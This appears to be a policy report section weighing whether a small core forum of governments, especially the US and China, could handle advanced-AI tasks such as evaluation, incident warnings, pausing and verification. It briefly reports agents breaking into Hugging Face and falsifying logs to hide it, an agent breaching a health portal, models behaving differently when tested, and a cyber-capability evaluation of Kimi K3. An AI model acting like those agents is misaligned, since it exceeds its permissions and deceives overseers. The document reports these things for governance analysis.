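A more familiar argument for small groups is that they have fewer relationships to manage. Among *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 120 for sixteen countries and 18,528 for the 193 members of the UN. If every pair had to settle its differences separately, a global agreement would take about 150 times as many conversations as one among sixteen countries.

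The number of pairs of countries is a poor guide to how hard a negotiation will be. A chair circulates a draft and each delegation responds to it, so the work grows with the number of parties rather than the number of pairs. Most delegations have no strong view on most paragraphs. Many governments also negotiate in blocs. If all 193 worked through ten blocs, there would be 45 pairs, fewer than among sixteen countries acting alone, although some of the bargaining would move inside the blocs. Two hostile powers make only one pair, but they may still struggle to agree.

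A stronger reason to limit numbers is the need for consent. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, starts from what the political scientist Arild Underdal called the "law of the least ambitious program": where each country must consent before an agreement binds it, the agreement can go no further than the least willing participant will accept. Adding a participant can lower that limit but cannot raise it. Victor thought the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, was confirming Underdal's pessimism. He proposed including fewer countries in the key agreements and choosing them for their importance to the problem.

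Adding countries can make unanimous agreement much less likely. If each country has a 99% chance of accepting a given text and decides independently, sixteen countries will all accept it about 85% of the time, and 193 countries about 14% of the time. In practice, governments influence each other, and negotiators usually weaken a text until nobody objects, so including more countries tends to produce a weaker agreement rather than no agreement. For example, the declaration that 86 countries adopted in New Delhi required almost nothing of them.

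Other writers on climate reached similar conclusions. Mignone (2016), in *International Cooperation in a Post-Kyoto World*, wrote that the success of any climate treaty depends on "perhaps 20 or fewer" nations. Victor, in *The New Politics of Climate Change*, later argued that smaller groups with more flexible legal instruments would be much more effective than broad UN talks, though he expected substantial warming even in the best case. Both arguments support trying small groups, but neither is based on a climate club that had already cut emissions. Both also depend on the fact that a few countries produce most of the emissions. A small group on AI would need to account for a similar share of whatever it was trying to control.

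### Sorting the tasks

Even then, whether a large share is enough depends on the problem. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global problems by whose effort solves them. One country's best effort can be enough for some problems, such as deflecting an asteroid. Climate change depends on total effort, so a large emitter's cuts can make up for a small emitter's neglect. Eradicating smallpox required every country to take part, because one country with continuing outbreaks could have reinfected all the others.

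Barrett was not writing about AI. Applied to the tasks that people propose for a core forum, his distinction gives roughly this result:

| Task | What success depends on | What a small group could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Mostly one party's best effort | Good tests that others can reuse |
| Incident warnings | One good report to raise the alarm, total effort to notice everything | Fast, confidential channels between members |
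| Pacing development | No defection by anyone near the front | A pause that lasts until outsiders catch up |
| Verification | Best effort to invent the methods, no defection in applying them | Checks on its own members |
| Defence against misuse | No defection to keep dangerous models out of circulation, total effort to protect their targets | Safeguards on members' models, and early help for defenders |
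| Access to benefits | Total effort, including the recipients' | The supply of models and computing power |

Evaluation is the most promising of these. If one team finds a reliable way to test whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, everyone else can use it. Evaluations still need a lot of improvement. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. Some models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Realistic test environments also cost far more to build than a set of exam questions, and few organisations have invested enough in them. A handful of governments with money, expertise and access to the leading companies could do much of this work.

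They would still have to persuade other governments to trust the results. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) used different tests, some of them secret, and rated it level with a model released about eight months earlier. CAISI's figure is probably better, because it committed to its overall set of tests in advance and secret tests are harder to train for. But the Chinese government has little reason to accept an American agency's verdict on a Chinese company when that verdict is based partly on questions it cannot see. A test run jointly by the two governments would be more useful to both.

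A small group would also miss some dangers. The United Nations panel notes that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text. It adds that a scam in East Africa might use local languages and mobile-money platforms that the designers of safeguards never considered. Countries outside the group would have to supply test cases for these dangers.

A small group can do only part of the work on incident warnings, too. One government that learns of a dangerous flaw can alert everybody, and a core group could pass on sensitive details that its members would never put in a public database. But noticing incidents takes many observers, especially for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see what people do with them and the first evidence may come from wherever the victims live. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts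 Institute of Technology already run incident databases, which a wider membership would make more complete.

Verification means checking that parties are keeping an agreement. A small group could develop the methods and apply them to itself, and it would help that a few companies dominate the industry. The UN panel reports that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI: ASML for the most advanced chip-making machines, TSMC for manufacturing the leading chips and Nvidia for designing them. Records from these companies could show where many of the chips went. Inspectors would still have to find chips that had changed hands since, and a member could build a data centre in a country that had not joined the agreement.

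Sharing the benefits of AI is the task least suited to a core forum. Its members could offer cheaper access to models or computing power, though they may not want to share their best models, and the recipients would have to do most of the remaining work. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and the UN panel says patients were saved partly because an existing care network could treat them. A small group of supplier countries cannot negotiate that kind of arrangement on a health ministry's behalf.

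### Who holds the computing power

A small group has the most obvious appeal for pacing, because so few countries are close to the forefront of AI development. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the UN panel. Companies train advanced models on clusters, which are large sets of chips that work together. The panel also counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from everyone else. By either measure, the two countries account for roughly nine-tenths of the total.

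The computing figures cover only the largest known clusters, so a secret one would be missing, and the shares reflect where the computers are, not who owns or rents them. China's share also differs between the two measures, at 15% of the computing power but about a third of the notable models. Private companies produced 91% of those models, so neither government directly controls its country's share, even if the figures seem to imply that it does.

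The figures also depart from the simple model's assumption of equal partners. If a country's sacrifice is proportional to the computing power it leaves idle, the United States would give up five times as much as China under an agreement that made both equally safe. Schelling could treat a large participant as several small ones, but only if its gain from others' restraint was larger in the same proportion as its own contribution. Olson observed that the largest members of a group generally carry more than their share of the burden, while smaller members carry less. A bargain between two unequal powers may therefore require one to compensate the other, even though only two parties have to agree.

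The other difficulty is the remaining 10%. A group with 90% of the activity can ignore the rest when the outcome depends on total effort, but when one defector can spoil the outcome, it matters whether 10% is enough to build something dangerous, and it may be. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on it, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released the previous August, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its model with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used. It labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if the true gap were half as large, Moonshot would have nearly matched a leading model within six months of its release, with much less computation.

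### How long a pause would hold

The same research suggests roughly how long outsiders would take to undermine a pause. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models, whose developers do not release the parameters.

Suppose every member of a core forum stops improving its models for twelve months, while outsiders start four months behind and continue at the members' former pace. The outsiders catch up after four months and are eight months ahead by the end. The best system in the world is then as capable as the members' own would have been after eight months of normal work, so the pause has delayed progress at the frontier by four months. During the last eight months of the pause, members would fall behind without delaying progress any further.

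The result depends heavily on the outsiders' speed. At half the members' former pace, they would catch up in eight months, while at a third or less, the pause would hold for the full year. They might well slow down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of "distilling" an Anthropic model, or training its own model on the other's outputs. If outsiders depend heavily on distillation, they will slow down when members stop producing new models to copy. But a pause would also give customers and engineers a reason to move to companies still making progress. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

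The four-month lag is uncertain and probably too low. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best available open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, and when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points on its index. According to a separate Epoch AI analysis, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

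There are other reasons to think the gap is wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its evidence is imperfect. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July after the period Epoch AI covered, suggests a narrower gap. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took its release as a sign that the American lead may have collapsed, partly because the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models.

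All these estimates need a further caution, because a lag between open-weight and closed models is not a lag between countries. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Anyone planning a pause among governments would want the lag between members and non-members, which depends on who joins. The available estimates compare different things:

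| Comparison | Estimated lag | When outsiders draw level at half pace |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Month 8, or month 12 |
| Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Month 14 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months | Month 16 |

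If China stayed out, Epoch AI's average lag of seven months between Chinese and American models would be the more relevant starting point. A twelve-month pause would then delay AI progress worldwide by about seven months if Chinese developers kept up the members' former pace, and they would have a large domestic supply of chips and engineers to draw on. If China joined, the outsiders would have only a tenth of the computing power in large clusters. They could start with the latest open-weight models from any country, but would probably improve them much more slowly.

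A core forum that includes both countries could therefore hold a pause for perhaps a year. One limited to the United States and its allies would gain only months. A pause that short might be worthwhile if the members needed time to fix a known flaw or finish a set of tests, but a pause of several years would soon restrain only the members.

### Two parties can still fail to agree

By this arithmetic, the best group is very small and contains the two leading powers, but that is also the group least likely to agree. To see why, suppose the simple model has only two countries. Restraint by either is worth 6 to each, and a country still gives up 10 by holding back. If both hold back, each receives 12 and ends 2 ahead. If only one does, it ends 4 behind and the other gains 6. Each therefore does better by refusing, whatever the other does, even though there is only one pair of negotiators.

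Rivalry makes this worse. The model includes only each country's safety, but a government may also care about being ahead. If it fears that its rival will use a lead in AI against it, it stands to lose far more than revenue by holding back alone.

Schelling examined what happens when a population divides into two equal blocs, each of which decides as one, and found four possible outcomes. The blocs may remain in the same trap as the two countries above. Each may do better by cooperating whatever the other does, since a large bloc captures more of the benefit of its own restraint. Each may prefer to do the opposite of the other. Or each may prefer to do the same as the other, in which case both will hold back if each is confident that the other will too.

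Whether a small forum could help the United States and China restrain themselves depends largely on what each government wants. If each would prefer mutual restraint to a lead of its own, the obstacle is mistrust, and a small forum with good verification could remove it. If each would cheat whenever it could, meetings will not help much without some penalty for cheating. Their public conduct doesn't show which is true, because a government that wanted mutual restraint but distrusted its rival would also race.

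The small groups that have worked so far have mostly avoided the problem of reaching agreement with China, as the leaders at Bletchley did when they agreed on testing without it. The G7 does not include China either, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China was preparing to host its own AI conference around the time of the G7's 2026 summit. An agreement on pacing among friendly governments leaves out China, the country that matters most on this issue after the United States. The American and Chinese governments also talk to each other directly and would not need a forum of sixteen to do so.

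An agreement between the two countries might not be good for everyone else. Schelling points out that conspirators setting up a monopoly can also be people overcoming a dilemma of this kind. Outsiders could find it hard to tell an agreement to limit who may build advanced AI from one to protect the two countries' lead.

### Problems that need everyone

The other main weakness of small groups is in preventing misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model in private. The United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse after publication as "almost none". A dangerous model therefore stays out of circulation only if every developer able to make one refrains from publishing its parameters.

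Kimi K3 shows how near this problem is. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks and published their findings within a week of its release, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never took full control of the target, whereas the best models did so about 20 times on average.

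The model was clearly behind, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They added that their test network had no active defenders and that real networks would be harder to attack. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this.

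The two agencies' work shows what a small group can do. Two governments assessed a third country's model in days, though the assessment gave them no power over whether Moonshot released it. The Decoder reports an earlier UK AISI estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that is right, freely available models will be able to do within a year whatever the best closed models can do to a computer network today. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

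Restraint by the leading developers delays the point at which a dangerous capability becomes widely available but doesn't prevent it, and more developers would have to hold back as training becomes cheaper. Each hospital, bank and electricity company also has to repair its own systems, and the UN panel considers the global South especially vulnerable because it has less capacity to resist and recover from attacks. A core forum's members would see a dangerous capability several months before it became widely available. They could use that time to find the flaws it exploits and prepare repairs, but these would protect a power grid in a country outside the forum only if its operators received them in time and had the staff to install them.

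## Whether existing forums already do the work

In early 2025, Velasco and colleagues argued for a core track partly because no other forum specialised in advanced AI. Since then, governments have created a US–China dialogue, a UN dialogue, a UN scientific panel and two rival blocs. Anyone who proposes a core forum now has to show that none of these bodies already does the work that forum would do, and that reforming one of them would be no easier than founding a new one.

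### A line between Washington and Beijing

The smallest of these forums has two members, the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the name does not limit the dialogue to advanced AI.

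The two governments had held a first session a few days earlier, during a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry said the session took place under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

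The trade talks already have a schedule and the attention of both leaders, and a new technical body would have to secure both. But the talks also tie AI safety to disputes over chips and rare earths. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Days before the leaders met again in November, Washington introduced new restrictions on China's access to AI technology that Bessent's own department had helped draft, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might collapse too, just when the two governments most needed a way to warn each other.

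In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". These aims are modest, but advocates of a core forum want it to discuss subjects such as testing before release.

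It is unclear whether the next round took place in November as planned, or what it achieved. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed the 27th, and Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as forthcoming three days earlier. Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would go beyond Bessent's plan to exchange good practice, which governments can do without requiring anything of their companies.

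Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. That week, the leaders also issued a written declaration with Russia that a nuclear war must never be fought, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A general reluctance to put commitments in writing therefore doesn't explain the lack of a text on military AI.

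### Who would answer the call

The incident channel is still mostly an agreement to set one up. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the White House announced the channel, the two governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

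Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their main AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the federal government early access to their models but does not require it.

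The threshold is hard to set. Triolo expects one trigger to be unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country by an AI agent, a system that acts by itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Triolo's trigger would probably cover that incident, so the American government would have to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure at an American company. Chan's higher threshold might not cover it, and the Chinese government might then hear about a dangerous kind of behaviour only after it had hurt somebody.

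Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel would have to work differently in each case. After an accident, the country where it happened knows most about it and can help the other country by explaining what happened. After an attack, the victim wants to know whether the other government was responsible, and has little reason to believe a denial.

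Even a well-run channel would reach only two governments. Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, would not be part of it. The American government could call an ally directly, but a country with weaker ties to either power would depend on one of them choosing to pass the warning on.

Several specialists doubt that the dialogue can grow much. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, though he still sees value in helping each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is to start a conversation about how each country sees those risks.

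China and the United States also describe the dialogue's place in AI governance differently. Asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the whole world, China's foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump has portrayed the two countries as the only leading players in AI and said they could set up safeguards together, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that cited CBS News. These statements suggest that China would accept a small forum subordinate to a broad one, while Trump sees less need for the broad one.

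### Testing among friendly governments

The international network of AI safety institutes is closer to a technical core forum. It grew out of a promise at the Seoul summit to link the institutes, and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that drops the word "safety" but describes the work more exactly.

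Members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. The tests have covered models' performance in different languages and, more recently, AI agents. These exercises are useful because two competent teams can get different scores from the same model if they word the questions differently or give it different tools. Governments that know why their results differ can more readily rely on each other's tests, so a small country doesn't have to repeat all of them.

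China does not belong to the network, so the network's joint exercises can't narrow disputes such as the one over CAISI's rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Brookings reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched its own initiative at a UN summit in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. If the two efforts develop separately, governments could have two sets of results and no agreed way to reconcile them.

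The American institute's position is also uncertain. CAISI has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But the June executive order sets up a separate, classified process for deciding which models it covers, and offers the government up to 30 days of access to them before release. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives CAISI's parent body only a consultative role. According to Brookings, it is unclear whether this process will connect with CAISI's testing. If it doesn't, the most sensitive findings about American models may be held by agencies outside the network that are used to secrecy.

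The network cannot make a company delay a model, and it was not designed to. Its members can tell their governments that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to decide what to do about it.

### The G7 and the G20

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group's main contribution on advanced AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, then a reporting framework that companies can use to publish how they manage risks. This overlaps considerably with the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.

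Governments updated the Hiroshima process's reporting framework around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later did not mention the process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online that called for age-appropriate AI systems. According to Brookings, their other AI discussions, some of them over lunch with technology executives, dealt with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

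The Évian summit suggests that a small membership doesn't keep a forum focused on severe risks from advanced AI unless its mandate does too. The seven rich democracies could have taken up advanced AI there, but the result that Brookings singles out was about children's safety. That may have been a sensible choice, since child safety is an urgent problem on which they could agree.

The G20's membership is closer to what a core forum would need. It includes the United States and China, as well as India and Brazil, which attended Évian only as guests. Its leaders endorsed AI principles in 2019, but these deal with AI in general. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, and The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet at the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Trump has said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so the summit was unlikely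 to found a new safety body. The two leaders could still use their own meeting to settle practical questions about the incident channel.

### The UN's dialogue and its scientists

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the closest to a broad forum. The General Assembly created it under the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part on equal terms, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions during a six-month consultation before the session.

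Safety was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities and effects, the gap between countries with and without access to AI, and human rights and oversight. The two-day meeting had four thematic sessions and a further plenary, so each theme had less than half a day. If every government had spoken about safety for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than nine hours. Governments can use a meeting like this to raise their concerns, but not to examine how a particular model behaves.

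Participants in a discussion that Brookings held later that month were mildly positive about the session. More than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments from the global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. To the core forum's advocates, this shows that universal membership does not guarantee that the country with the most advanced AI will be seriously involved.

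The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Governments may well renew it, since they are due to review the whole Global Digital Compact at the same time. But unless they renew it, a plan for two separate forums could not use the Dialogue as the broad one after that session.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a three-year remit and 40 members from all five UN regions, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its first report covered seven areas, from the direction of AI science to children's safety. On advanced AI, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.

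The panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel more useful to governments that disagree, but it also means the panel can report that control methods are falling behind and cannot propose what governments should do about it. The panel also does not replace the safety institutes, because it assesses existing evidence, and much of the evidence about advanced models comes from the companies that built them.

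Scientific reviews are the clearest duplication in the present arrangement. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, also reviews the science for policymakers, and Bengio leads it too. Brookings notes that the two reports cover some of the same issues, including biological risks and job disruption, and that both identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Agreement between two reports may make each more convincing, but a third would add little. A core forum could use both and spend its own money on testing.

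### Two blocs

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. After ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

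China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in that city. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, while Brookings sees it as part of an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.

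Neither Pax Silica nor the Chinese organisation is a safety forum. Pax Silica's members want to be sure they can buy chips and minerals, and the Chinese organisation's members mainly want technology and help in using it. A government could belong to either without discussing whether a model might help someone build a weapon. But at the Shanghai conference, China's planning agency released a cooperation plan that includes "security governance" among eight areas, so the Chinese side may take up safety later.

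The blocs still matter to a core forum because they affect whom each power trusts and what each can offer. According to TechRadar, the US government tightened its rules in November 2026 on companies that use advanced chips through data centres abroad, a practice that had let Chinese organisations rent computing power they could not buy. A country that wants American chips may now have to show that it will not pass on access to them. If another country builds its hospitals and schools around Chinese models, it will have reason to favour Chinese standards for testing them. After some years, a dispute about how to test a model could also be a dispute about whose technology a country uses, which would make joint testing harder to arrange.

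The division isn't complete. Pax Silica's declaration is nonbinding, so it doesn't legally prevent a signatory from joining the Chinese organisation as well. Pax Silica might also help verify a limit on AI development. Its members include the home countries of Nvidia and ASML. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, supports its principles. The State Department is also funding a system to certify the origin of semiconductors and other goods in transit, starting with a pilot project in Panama's ports, and inspectors would need records of that kind. But the system is meant to speed up trade between American partners. The Chinese government could easily see it as a way to enforce export controls, and would probably want records it had helped to design.

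### Gap, duplication or poor coordination

The table lists the tasks of advanced-AI safety alongside the bodies that come closest to doing them. Most tasks have such a body, but it either does not include China or lacks the means to act.

| Task | Closest existing bodies | Do the US and China both take part? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Safety institutes' network; US–China dialogue | Only in the dialogue | Joint tests that both governments accept |
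| Incident warnings | US–China channel; G7 discussions | Only in the channel | Staff, a threshold, company reporting and a way to warn other countries |
| Pacing development | None | No | A mandate to negotiate limits |
| Verification | None; Pax Silica may produce useful records | No | An agreement to verify, and inspectors whom both sides trust |
| Defence against misuse | Individual safety institutes; a planned US clearinghouse for software flaws | No | A reliable way to get repairs to countries outside the group |
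| Access to benefits | UN Dialogue; the Chinese organisation | Only in the UN Dialogue | Models, computing power and local capacity |
| Scientific assessment | UN panel; International AI Safety Report | The UN created its panel for all members | Fuller access to companies' evidence |

The gap that Velasco and colleagues described does exist for pacing and verification. No existing body has the job of negotiating limits on advanced AI or checking that they are kept. But governments have left this gap open on purpose. Before the September summit, Trump said of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. A new forum that included both governments would also need their consent. Founding one would make sense if they wanted limits and lacked a place to negotiate them, but there is little sign at present that they want limits.

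A new forum is more likely to duplicate existing ones if it leaves China out. A forum of the United States and its allies would have nearly the same members as the G7 and the safety institutes' network, and could do little that those bodies cannot. It might get leaders to spend more time on advanced AI, which the G7 did not do at Évian. But few officials understand how to test these systems, and each new body would take some of them away from testing.

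For warnings and evaluation, the problem is mostly poor coordination. The US–China channel has the right members but no known staff, and the safety institutes, which do have staff, don't include China. Triolo suggested that the channel's technical staff could work through existing safety institutions. The institutes could also pass warnings to countries outside the channel, once the two governments agreed which details they could share. This could be done without another summit or a founding treaty, but the American and Chinese governments would have to let technical experts into a dialogue that trade officials now lead, and keep it going when the trade talks go badly.

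Coordination is a fairly easy way to test whether governments are ready for a more ambitious forum, though it will not produce an agreement they do not want. If the United States and China cannot settle who staffs the channel and what should trigger a warning, they are very unlikely to agree on limits and inspections. If the channel works and other governments begin to depend on its warnings, the case for turning it into a core forum and admitting some of those governments will be much stronger.

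## Which countries would belong

If the US–China channel grew into a core forum, its founders would have to decide which other governments to admit. Velasco and colleagues would choose Track 1's members by AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. They join these criteria with "and/or" and set no thresholds, so a country might need to meet only one of them or all four. They then list sixteen potential members without saying which criteria each one meets: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the EU, five EU member states (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

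All sixteen countries took part at Bletchley, according to the UK government's attendance list. Thirteen other participants would be left out: Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. They include every African and Latin American country that attended. The selection therefore looks more like a shortened version of the British invitation list than the result of applying criteria to the whole world. The paper mentions geographical diversity as a factor to consider but leaves it out of its recommended criteria.

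Switzerland's omission is the most awkward in practice because of the memo's rule on hosting. When its president, Guy Parmelin, offered Geneva for 2027, he called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). None of the four criteria measures that. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, says it might be important for hosts to have frontier companies at home. Because this would exclude most countries, it suggests that a leading AI state and another country co-host each summit. Switzerland could then host without joining the core.

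### Four rules and the lists they produce

"Capabilities" and "talent" are too vague to determine which countries belong. Founders could instead pick a rule that outsiders can check. The table applies four such rules, each with a strict and a looser reading.

| Rule | Strict reading | A looser reading adds | Task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of a frontier developer | United States, and China if the rule tolerates a lag of some months | Canada, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | Pacing development |
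| Share of computing power | United States (75%), China (15%) | At most ten others, with 1% each | Pacing and verification |
| Control of a vital part of the chip supply chain | Netherlands, Taiwan, United States | Japan, South Korea, and China for its rare earths | Verification |
| A working AI safety institute | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | Evaluation and incident warnings |

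The looser version of the first rule counts any country where a company that signed the Seoul commitments is based. The computing shares come from the UN panel and cover the largest known clusters in 2025. All other countries together have 10%, so at most ten of them can have 1% or more. The strict version of the supply-chain rule counts a country if one of its companies has at least 80% of the world market at some step, as ASML, TSMC and Nvidia do. The looser version also counts Japan for its chipmaking materials and South Korea for its memory chips. The strict list for safety institutes contains the two governments that tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release, and the looser list adds the other founding members of the institutes' network.

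Only the United States is on every strict list. China is on two. It has organisations that evaluate models, but none belongs to the network. If the founders admitted every country that met any of the rules, even loosely, they would have fourteen members, not counting the unidentified countries with 1% of the computing power. Twelve of the fourteen are on the memo's list, and the other two are Taiwan and Kenya. Germany, India, Italy and Spain would be excluded. The EU would still represent the three European countries, but India would have no representative.

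Founders can justify almost any list of members by choosing a suitable membership rule, so they need to settle the forum's task first. A forum that negotiates a pause in AI development needs the governments whose companies could break the pause. If it also traces chips, it needs the governments that can open chip manufacturers' records. Neither task requires Australia, which could contribute much more to a forum on testing methods. The memo uses a single list for all these purposes, and that list includes Spain but omits Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

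### The hardest cases

Taiwan has a very strong practical claim to membership but the worst diplomatic position. China regards the island as part of its territory and would not join a forum that admitted it as a state. APEC, the Pacific group that met in Shenzhen in November 2026, avoids this problem by calling its members "economies", and Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei. A core forum could do the same. Alternatively, it could ask the chipmaker TSMC for records and exclude Taiwan's government, which would then have no say in rules for the island's most important industry.

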